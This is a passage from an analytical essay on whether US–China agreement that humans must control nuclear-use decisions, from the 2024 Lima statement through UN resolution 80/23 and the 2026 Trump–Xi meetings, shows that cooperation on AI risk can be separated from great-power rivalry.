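During the same thaw, China halted nuclear talks with the United States because of the wider rivalry. Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese foreign ministry had led a day of talks on arms control and non-proliferation in Washington on 6 November 2023, but no second round followed. Asked on 17 July 2024 about American complaints that Beijing was declining one, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China had decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), he blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan and said the United States had to respect China's core interests and create the necessary conditions for dialogue.

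*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) listed four packages that the United States had approved since the Washington meeting. They included $300 million in spare parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. The four totaled just over $1 billion, although Taiwan does not buy everything Washington approves. Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesperson, replied that Beijing "undermines strategic stability" by tying nuclear talks to the arms sales.

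The strongest evidence in the record that AI risk can be separated from rivalry is that Xi affirmed human control of nuclear decisions even though Washington never met Lin's condition. If Beijing had applied that condition to every nuclear subject, there would have been no Lima statement. On 25 October 2024, three weeks before the summit, the State Department approved a further package of air defence missiles and radars for Taiwan worth about $2 billion, nearly twice as much as the four earlier packages combined, and China's foreign ministry protested.

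This argument would be even stronger if the arms sales had been the only reason for the suspension. Kulacki (2024), who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that they were in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*. He pointed out that Lin had also mentioned other, unnamed American actions that damaged trust. In his account, both delegations left the Washington meeting disappointed, the Americans because they had wanted to learn more about China's nuclear plans and the Chinese because they had seen no sign that the United States would consider giving up "strategic competition" as the basis of its policy.

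Kulacki also described an unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months later between senior Chinese nuclear experts and American counterparts. One Chinese participant, who had attended such meetings for many years, told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and blamed the United States. The Chinese experts' views reached senior officials, and Kulacki thought it highly likely that these views influenced the suspension.

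If Kulacki is right, Taiwan was partly a convenient public reason for leaving talks that Chinese officials already thought pointless. The suspension would then be weaker evidence that Beijing makes nuclear cooperation depend on Taiwan, and the two sides would have had less to overcome to reach the Lima agreement. But if his explanation is correct, Beijing also had a wider grievance, and Washington had done nothing about that by November either. In both accounts, Xi accepted the sentence while China's stated objection remained unresolved.

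China probably agreed to the Lima sentence without reopening the suspended arms control talks because the sentence required no further meetings. Both decisions are consistent with Beijing withholding negotiations when it is angry but still endorsing principles it already accepts. If that is the pattern, the prospects are good for statements about AI risk but much worse for inspections, incident reports or joint tests, which require officials to meet regularly.

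### An easy item

The second premise, that the leaders agreed despite their disputes, is much weaker if negotiators picked the one item on which nobody disagreed. There is good reason to think they did, since Sullivan, who had called human control a "straightforward proposition" in Lima, later wrote that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted to give AI control of nuclear weapons. If officials discuss several AI risks and announce agreement only on the easiest, that is little evidence that they can agree on the others.

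Diplomats also ordinarily choose easy items first. Before the Trump–Xi meeting in November 2026, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expected the two governments to "pick something relatively easy" to show results and build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He gave farm trade as an example and contrasted it with contentious issues such as AI and chip export controls, so two years after Lima he still did not regard AI as an easy subject.

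Sullivan's answer is that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", and the year of negotiation supports him. Four months before Lima, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) called a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop of nuclear command and control "highly implausible". It recommended breaking the "loop" into parts to find a lowest common denominator instead. The Lima statement was not a formal pact and did not cover all of command and control, so it did not disprove the forecast. It looks more like the common denominator that the article had recommended.

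Both sides of this argument have a point. The substance was easy to agree on because neither military had to change anything, but the diplomacy was hard because China distrusted American proposals and was avoiding nuclear talks. The diplomatic difficulty is the relevant one for judging whether a poor political climate prevents agreement, and the Lima statement shows that two hostile bureaucracies can overcome it. It does not show whether they could also agree to something that one of their militaries or AI companies opposed.

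### No announced trade

The third premise matters because an agreement made in exchange for a concession would not be separate from the rivalry. If Xi had agreed to the sentence in return for, say, a delay in new sanctions, future cooperation on AI would depend on what Washington was willing to concede each time.

Neither readout mentions a concession made in return for the statement, but governments often keep such concessions secret. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, and American officials denied for years that there had been a trade. When a reporter asked Sullivan about Americans detained in China, he said that the leaders had discussed the matter in Lima but that he had nothing to announce. Eleven days later China freed three Americans, and the United States released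 several Chinese citizens at about the same time. Nothing links this exchange to the nuclear sentence, but it shows that the public record of the Lima meeting left out negotiations that were still under way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the meeting an analyst saw a 20% chance that one government would make a concession in return for the statement, and that governments announce half of such concessions. If neither government announced one, the analyst's estimate would fall only to about 11%.

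Later events are better evidence than the silence. On 2 December 2024, just over two weeks after Lima, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls again, restricting exports of advanced memory and adding about 140 companies to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. After the October arms package and the December controls, it is hard to believe that Washington had made concessions on Taiwan or chips in return for the statement. It may still have offered a smaller favour. The two governments were certainly exchanging favours, since each had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, and they supported each other's bids to host the APEC and G20 summits in 2026.

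The statement may also have required no concessions from either government. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued that the two governments had negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. In their view, each had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. They offered no evidence from the negotiations, but their account is consistent with what is known about both countries' practice.

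Their account removes the reason to suspect a hidden trade, but it also makes the statement a smaller achievement. If each government would have done the same thing alone, neither needed the other to cooperate, so they did not have to separate cooperation from rivalry.

### From launch decisions to AI development

The fourth premise is that other AI risks are like this one. But the Lima sentence is a pledge about nuclear safety, and it doesn't affect which models a company may train, what those models can do or who may use them. Most other AI risks arise from these choices.

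Sullivan's 2026 essay lists reasons why AI systems are harder to manage than nuclear weapons. The same model can speed up scientific research and help an army to kill people, so limiting the danger often limits the benefit too. Private companies build the models, at least in the United States, so more parties have to accept any restraint. Each government also faces threats from terrorists and from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, as well as from the other government.

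Proposals for US–China cooperation differ greatly in how closely they resemble the Lima pledge:

| Measure | Effect on the contest for AI capability | Trust in the other side's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | none | little needed |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | small, unless the methods reveal what a model can do | little needed |
| Warning each other of serious AI incidents | small | some needed, since a government could hide an incident |
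| Safeguards against AI help with biological weapons | moderate, especially for models that anyone can download | some needed |
| No autonomous cyberattacks | large for military and intelligence agencies | a great deal needed |
| Limits on training the most capable models | large | a great deal needed |

The Lima statement is a reasonable precedent for the measures near the top of this table, but almost none for those at the bottom. Even a modest safety measure can become part of the competition in ways its supporters didn't intend. MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake for American officials to use risk talks to press China on open-source models, which users can download and modify. Almost all of China's models are open-source, and Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. Xi told Biden in Lima that China's right to development was a red line,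 and a limit on Chinese AI could easily cross it.

The same thing can happen in the other direction. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and it gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Chinese banks and hospitals could use such a model for defence, but it could also help Chinese hackers and AI developers. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who called the idea of sharing it "politically radioactive" in the United States.

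A defender of the fourth premise could reply that safety and capability can sometimes be separated. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) pointed to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on this technology during the Cold War, because preventing rogue officers from firing Soviet weapons made Americans safer too. The locks did not make the weapons more powerful. Some AI safety techniques may likewise add safety without adding capability, but others make a model more reliable and therefore more useful, including to an army.

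### Whether cooperation on AI needs détente

For years China officially held that cooperation depends on the relationship as a whole. When the American climate envoy John Kerry visited in September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. China acted on this position in 2022, suspending military contacts and talks on climate change and drugs after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

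Some Chinese experts take a similar view of AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations with the United States were damaging joint efforts to manage AI risks. The state-run Global Times defended the July suspension of nuclear talks in *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024), quoting Chinese analysts who blamed American efforts to contain China for spoiling the talks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* applied this reasoning to chips, arguing that the aggressive American approach to China's AI industry could upend progress towards a global AI safety framework.

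Other Chinese scholars think that the danger can bring rivals together. In March 2024 in Beijing, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the public policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua, signed a statement on red lines for AI with Western researchers. They recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to avoid nuclear catastrophe in the depths of the Cold War. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, likewise based its hope on a shared instinct for self-preservation. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argued that Washington could cooperate with China to reduce AI risk without giving up "vigorous competition".

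Charlie Andrade, an American student, built a longer argument on the Lima statement in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). He thinks AI is easier to govern than trade because only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, and most have close ties to the state. He concludes that cooperation can rest on "shared exposure rather than shared values". He overstates the case when he claims that the statement was more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years, since the greenhouse gas emissions targets they jointly announced in 2014 were considerably more demanding.

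A common danger also did not keep the two countries' climate talks going in 2022, or the military talks meant to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials seem to regard such contacts partly as something they can withhold to show displeasure, so the contacts are least dependable when tension is highest.

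Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, has proposed a way around this problem called "AI safety in parallel" (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). Each country would reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would share what they learn. Binding agreements with real enforcement are probably not achievable for now. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the idea and suggest the Lima statement as a possible model for any understandings these exchanges produce.

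Parallel action depends little on détente, because most of it continues when the talks stop. But it can't address a risk that each government would reduce only if the other did too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for going beyond parallel steps to agreements that constrain China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. He also favours tighter export controls and believes they would not rule out cooperation on safety. In Geneva in 2024, however, the Chinese delegation kept raising export controls. McGuire may be right about what Washington could accept, but Beijing would also have to agree to discuss limits on its AI while the United States was restricting its access to chips.

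Cold War history gives each side some support. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites the missile treaties that Richard Nixon signed in Moscow in 1972, while the two superpowers continued to compete. The treaties show that rivals can cooperate, but Nixon signed them during a détente, so they don't show that rivals can cooperate without one. Permissive action links are a better example for the optimists, because a senior Pentagon official discussed the idea in public in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

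SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, is an intermediate case. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying it, yet both countries broadly observed its limits for several years. Bad relations stopped the treaty's approval but did not make either side abandon limits it found acceptable.

### The test of a rupture

We would expect the Lima statement to exist and survive whether AI risk can be separated from rivalry or rivals can merely agree on words that require no concessions. Neither government would gain by announcing that it no longer believed in human control, however angry it was. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled military talks but did not withdraw from the statement on nuclear war that Xi and the other P5 leaders had made seven months earlier.

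A serious rupture, such as a clash near Taiwan, would be more informative if it came while the two governments had a working arrangement on AI that required each to give something up, such as reporting dangerous incidents to the other or holding back models that failed an agreed test. Beijing would then have to choose which contacts to suspend. If it broke off military and trade talks but kept sending incident reports and let its AI experts keep meeting their American counterparts, without asking for anything in return, that would be strong evidence that cooperation on AI risk can be separated from the diplomatic climate. If it suspended the AI contacts too, as it has done with talks on climate and drugs, the sceptics would have the better explanation of the Lima statement, which is that a good year in relations made it possible.

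An arrangement that restricted AI models would also test whether AI risk can be separated from the competition for capability, especially if the country that was behind complied. It would test whether the risk can be separated from distrust only if one government complied while it suspected the other of cheating and could not check.

The renewed AI talks of 2026 have not yet tested whether AI risk can be separated from rivalry. They began during what CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) called a "fragile US-China detente", and although Washington issued new chip curbs in the week of the November summit, the two presidents met as planned. The 2024 Geneva dialogue could not test this either, because the officials met only once before Biden left office.

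## Whether the commitment held after Biden left office

Neither government renounced the Lima statement after Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, but the commitment could still weaken if nobody repeated it or built on it. Two events tested how much of it remained: a UN resolution that quoted the statement, and Trump's meetings with Xi in 2026.

American policy hardly changed. On 31 October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, a French diplomat told a UN committee that the United States, Britain and France reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). In May 2026, the Trump administration wrote in its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's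 nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association.

Biden's 2022 posture review had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The 2026 wording allows no exceptions, but it no longer mentions every critical action, so a government could argue that involving one person at one point is enough. Both versions go further than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima.

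This is only modest evidence that the Lima statement held, because the United States would probably have kept its 2022 policy without it. Chinese policy is the better test, since the promise was new for China. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. That is consistent with what Xi affirmed in Lima, but the passage covers weapon systems in general and does not repeat the sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

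### A resolution that quoted Lima

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 on a resolution about AI in NC3. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as sponsors. None of the six has nuclear weapons. When Mexico introduced the draft on 30 October, its delegate stressed that it would cost the UN nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

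The Lima sentence appears in the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly took note of the affirmation by China and the United States and urged "other similar explicit declarations". Its wording is slightly firmer than the original. Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to" maintain human control, whereas the Assembly noted their affirmation "to" maintain it, which sounds more like a commitment. The Assembly also added that the affirmation concerned the development of military AI, which the original sentence did not mention.

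The resolution attributes the broader 2022 commitment to France and Britain alone, although the United States had signed the same working paper. Readers could therefore think that the United States had made only the narrower commitment from Lima.

In the operative part, the Assembly went well beyond the Lima statement by demanding that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their NC3 systems, whether or not those systems use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. A government that let software alone judge a missile warning could comply with the Lima statement but not with this demand.

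The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish doctrines stating that such systems will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asked these states to explain, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they put the doctrines into practice. The Lima statement required neither publication nor explanation. The Assembly also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

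General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so even the verb "demands" creates no legal duty. The resolution therefore has about the same legal force as the Lima statement, but the two differ in what a government would have to do and show to comply.

### How the nuclear powers voted

The First Committee, where all members debate disarmament before the Assembly votes, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

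Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six opposed the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. One describes the technical limits of AI, including malfunction, intrusion and "hallucinations", which are false outputs that appear factual. The other is the decision to return to the subject in 2026. The table combines the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) with national positions collected by the Arms Control Association.

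| State | Whole text | AI's technical limits | Back on the agenda in 2026 | Its own stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | against | against | against | a human in the loop for informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| United Kingdom | against | against | against | human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | against | against | against | the 2022 formula, noted again in 2026 |
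| Russia | against | against | against | human judgment plays "a decisive role" |
| China | abstained | abstained | abstained | human control of the decision, and of relevant weapon systems |
| India | abstained | abstained | abstained | nuclear decisions remain under human control |
| Pakistan | abstained | for | abstained | supports human control over decisions on nuclear use |
| Israel | against | against | against | none listed |
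| North Korea | against | abstained | abstained | none listed |

The committee held no separate vote on the paragraph that demands human control or on the one that quotes the Lima statement. Delegations can ask for a vote on any paragraph, so a government that objected to the principle could have forced a vote on it. In 2025, delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of proposals. Those that asked for separate votes on this draft chose the passages on AI's faults and on the plan to discuss the subject again.

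### The reasons they gave

In a joint statement, the three Western powers said they could not support the resolution because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they restated their own promise to keep humans in control of every critical action. The resolution mentions benefits only for nuclear disarmament, where AI might help verify that a state has destroyed its weapons. It describes no benefits of AI in warning or communications, the uses a military would care about.

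The Lima sentence had done little to bring Washington and Beijing together at the UN. In the rest of the joint statement, the three governments commented on other drafts and complained that one unnamed nuclear-weapon state was carrying out a "significant and opaque build-up" of its arsenal, which can only mean China. Washington voted against the resolution and Beijing abstained, although they could have presented it as a success for a principle they had announced together.

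The best guides to the other nuclear powers' votes are statements they made elsewhere, though these do not explain the votes directly. In a comment to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. In its report to the 2026 treaty conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. The Arms Control Association quotes both documents in unofficial machine translation.

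Russia's objection to undefined terms is reasonable, though "a decisive role" is no better defined than "human control". Russia seems to believe that humans should be in charge and that no other state should have a say in how. That would explain a vote against the resolution. That position also allows a system like Perimeter, because its duty officers still play a decisive part.

China's abstention is the hardest vote to explain. The request for published doctrines mainly affected China and Russia, because the Western governments had already published theirs. China has not even disclosed whether Xi could order a launch alone, so it was unlikely to welcome a request to describe how humans oversee its command system. But voting against a text that quoted Xi would have been awkward, and abstaining let China avoid either endorsing the request or opposing his words. This is a guess based on China's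 interests, and Beijing may have had other reasons.

Pakistan supported the principle in a statement to the UN and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan had also endorsed the 2024 Seoul blueprint, which contains the wider formula. It still abstained on the resolution as a whole, although it voted for the paragraph on AI's technical limits. No other nuclear-armed state voted for any part of the text.

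### Principle, wording or forum

In a single statement, the United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution and promised to uphold human control, so the votes against it do not show that the nuclear powers reject the principle. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of it. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and little is known about what either intends.

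The wording's wider scope cannot be the main reason for the Western votes either, since these governments had accepted a comparably wide formula three years earlier. Their 2022 pledge does leave them more room, because it applies to "critical" actions and they decide which actions are critical. The Assembly's demand covers entire systems and comes from other states. But these governments complained about the unfavourable picture of AI, and their votes against the paragraph on its technical limits fit that complaint. Scope is a more plausible objection for China, which has never accepted anything as wide as the 2022 formula.

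The abstentions of American allies are weak evidence of their views on the principle, because a government that relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence has reason not to vote against Washington on a nuclear text. South Korea and the Netherlands both abstained, although South Korea had hosted the summit that produced the Seoul blueprint and the Netherlands had hosted the previous one in The Hague. Germany, Japan and Canada also abstained, while Australia voted in favour.

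The AI resolution came from states that want to abolish nuclear weapons, and it opens by calling the elimination of these weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Nuclear powers often oppose such texts. On the same day in the same committee, five states voted against a resolution on a southern hemisphere free of nuclear weapons: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five also opposed the AI resolution. This overlap suggests that much of the opposition was a habitual response to disarmament proposals from states without nuclear weapons.

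The United States also objected to UN efforts to control AI, but it did so when explaining its vote on a different resolution. In the same session, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to adopt a general resolution on AI in the military domain. The United States voted against it after supporting a similar text in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI" and that the resolution risked leading to "centralized control" of the technology. The United States opposed the nuclear resolution on the narrower ground it shared with Britain and France.

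Still, the changed US vote on the general resolution is the clearest effect of the change of president. Trump's diplomats turned against UN texts on military AI that Biden's diplomats had supported, while keeping the American promise on nuclear weapons. They also said they welcomed talks on military AI with other countries "outside the UN", and a bilateral statement like the one in Lima would fit that preference. France, Britain and China neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it, so hostility to the UN as a forum for military AI does not explain their votes on nuclear command.

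On balance, the nuclear powers objected more to the text and who had written it than to the idea of human control. Some governments that voted no had already promised more than the Lima statement did, so a no vote is almost no evidence of whether a government will keep humans in charge. But the result does count against the hope that the Lima commitment would spread easily. Neither the United States nor China voted for the text, even though it gave them a chance to have most of the world endorse the sentence they had agreed on in Lima.

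### The follow-up in 2026

The third REAIM summit on military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, but that the United States and China did not. China had also stayed out of the Seoul blueprint. The United States had endorsed that blueprint under Biden, so its decision not to sign in Spain was a second retreat from multilateral texts on military AI.

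The UN returned to the question of AI in nuclear command in autumn 2026 because the General Assembly had put it on the agenda. RSIS had called resolution 80/23 a key platform for continued dialogue, and at least one nuclear power, India, used it for that purpose. On 19 October, the member of parliament Manish Tewari said on India's behalf that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (2026). He conceded that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

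Tewari's sentence closely matches the one from Lima and is no broader in scope. India and Pakistan, which had said nothing on the subject when Depp wrote in early 2024, have both since addressed it. There is no evidence that Biden and Xi prompted them to do so, but more governments now publicly support the principle than when the two men met.

The outcome of any follow-up vote on AI in nuclear command is unclear. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the First Committee was voting on nuclear resolutions by 27 October, when it adopted Japan's annual text on abolishing nuclear weapons with 150 votes in favour, but does not mention the AI text. It also reports that the treaty conference to which Washington and Moscow had sent their pledges ended in May without consensus, so those pledges remained national statements.

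The great powers drew further apart on what the UN should do about AI. In a Security Council debate in September 2026, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In November, Russia won a committee vote on its own AI resolution by 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Western states objected to its passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies.

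Russia had expressly excluded military uses from its text. So it is willing to promote AI rules at the UN as long as they don't apply to its armed forces. This position is consistent with its vote against resolution 80/23 and made Russia the least likely of the three largest nuclear powers to sign a joint rule on AI in nuclear command.

### Beijing and Washington

Xi received Trump in Beijing in May 2026 and visited Washington in September. Their talks in Shenzhen in November were their third substantial meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A joint restatement of the Lima sentence at any of these meetings would have been the simplest sign that the commitment had outlasted Biden's presidency.

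There is little sign that Trump and Xi issued a new statement on human control in May. When the Arms Control Association reviewed its list of national commitments in July 2026, it included the American report from May, but for China it still listed only the Lima statement and the 2025 white paper. Its researchers were looking for this kind of statement and would probably have included a new one.

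There is less evidence about September. Press reports before the Shenzhen summit mention that China and the United States had addressed the question earlier, but do not mention a restatement in Washington. When an American official finally described an understanding between Trump and Xi about humans and military AI, he presented it as agreed in Shenzhen. The two governments probably did not repeat the Lima sentence in public at either earlier meeting.

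### An easy item that went missing

Shenzhen looked more promising. By the second week of November, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, was reporting that American, Chinese and Russian working groups had spent several weeks preparing an agenda for a three-way summit, and that AI in nuclear command and control was a leading subject.

The paper's unnamed sources said the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda and the negotiators had turned to subjects on which they might agree, according to Vedomosti's summary, *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026). According to a fuller summary by the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні, *США, Китай і Росія готують переговори про ШІ та ядерну зброю*, one source called a deal on AI an easy result because it would largely match positions the three governments had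 already stated.

Some of the ideas under discussion would have required more of the three leaders than others. They could repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, agree that a human makes the final decision on nuclear use, or promise to notify each other of missile launches. Launch notification was a current issue because China had drawn criticism in July for testing a submarine-launched missile without the standard warning. A ban on cyberattacks or AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems was also possible but less likely. It would have covered a danger that the Lima sentence does not address.

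The reports identified Russia as the obstacle. It had not publicly backed the American and Chinese position that humans must control decisions on nuclear use. *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a summary by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg, attributed Moscow's caution to fear that formal limits on command systems would restrict its freedom of action. This does not contradict Russia's report to the treaty conference, which described a practice that Russia remained free to change.

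Trump, Xi and Putin met for a little over an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement all three governments had endorsed in January 2022. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for it. The other points were UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

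That account mentions no clause on AI, and neither does Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, which describes the White House's statement on the meeting. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* does report that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on trade, AI and regional conflicts. It may have been summarising their conversation rather than the declaration, since the declaration reportedly did not mention Ukraine or Iran. Even if Gulf News is right, a general pledge to cooperate on AI would not establish who decides on nuclear use.

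The absence of the human-control clause may weaken the argument that the Lima statement was only words that demanded nothing of the governments making it. If that were so, three governments looking for something to announce should have been glad to repeat it, as they did the equally undemanding sentence about nuclear war. One possible explanation is that Russia saw a risk the other two did not, because a line about AI might become the first step towards rules on its command system. Another is that there was little time to agree on the clause. The leaders had about 70 minutes, and officials had been arguing over the format until the week before, with Beijing wanting prepared statements and Washington a freer discussion. The reports do not settle which mattered more, but Russia's record at the UN makes the first explanation credible.

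Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the nuclear sentence positive but said "we need much more than rhetoric". The promised dialogue is still more than China accepted in Lima, where it agreed to no further nuclear talks. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. Officials could discuss AI in either setting if the meetings happen.

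### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi also met alone that day. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had announced a new AI dialogue with China earlier in the month, told CNBC what they had agreed. He said humans should "always be involved" when SI makes a military decision of any kind, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". "SI", short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, contains the full remark.

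If that is what the two leaders agreed, it covers far more than Lima did:

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the decision to use nuclear weapons | any military decision, with a stricter rule for "major military actions" |
| What humans do | control the decision | are "involved" |
| American record | White House readout on the day | a cabinet member's interview the next day |
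| Chinese record | three official texts within hours | Xinhua's account of a remark by Xi about AI in general |
| Terms left undefined | human control | involved, major, autonomous |

The wider scope would close gaps in the Lima sentence, which does not cover an AI attack with conventional weapons on another country's missile silos. Such an attack would surely count as a major military action, so under Bessent's version a machine could not launch it on its own. The same is probably true of a cyber operation that shuts down a rival's nuclear command network, although a government could call that espionage rather than military action.

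But Bessent's version requires less of the human. A person could be "involved" without having the control to stop a decision, for instance by only approving the plan months earlier or receiving a report while the attack was under way. Humans were clearly involved in Ukraine's AI-assisted drone strikes on Russian bomber bases, but the understanding would leave unclear whether that involvement was enough.

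The two halves of the remark are also hard to reconcile. If humans must be involved in every military decision, it is unclear why the ban on autonomy should apply only to major actions. Bessent may have meant that AI can act alone in small engagements under general human supervision, or he may have been speaking loosely and meant a single rule. Negotiators drafting a text would have had to choose between these readings. The difference hardly matters for a nuclear launch, which is as major as any military action. Both readings rule out a machine that launches by itself, but neither ensures that the leader has a real choice.

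Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding because, without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He added that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. A real rule on all major military actions would therefore require both armed forces to give something up, which the Lima sentence did not. That is a reason to want more evidence that the two leaders agreed to such a rule.

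The evidence for the agreement is poor. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Trump described it more vaguely than his Treasury secretary did, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. At the APEC summit he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful". Opposing regulation in general is compatible with accepting a limit on military AI, but Trump's remarks do not suggest that he had just negotiated one in detail.

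The nearest thing to Chinese confirmation is a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This supports Bessent on the general subject, but Xi was describing what the two countries should do, not what they had agreed, and the quoted words don't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. After Lima, by contrast, the Chinese foreign ministry listed the nuclear sentence among the two leaders' "common understandings".

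As in 2024, headlines made the result sound firmer than it did in the source. Bessent had said that humans should be involved, but Rediff's headline was that humans "will always control" military AI.

Good relations evidently weren't enough to produce a written restatement. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that ties had been "generally stable and improved" during his presidency, and the two had met more often that year than Biden and Xi usually did. Biden's officials had asked for the 2024 statement for more than a year before they got it. Trump had talked mostly about reducing the number of nuclear weapons, and China still insists that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. A statement on AI seems to need both a decent relationship and somebody in government who makes it a priority.

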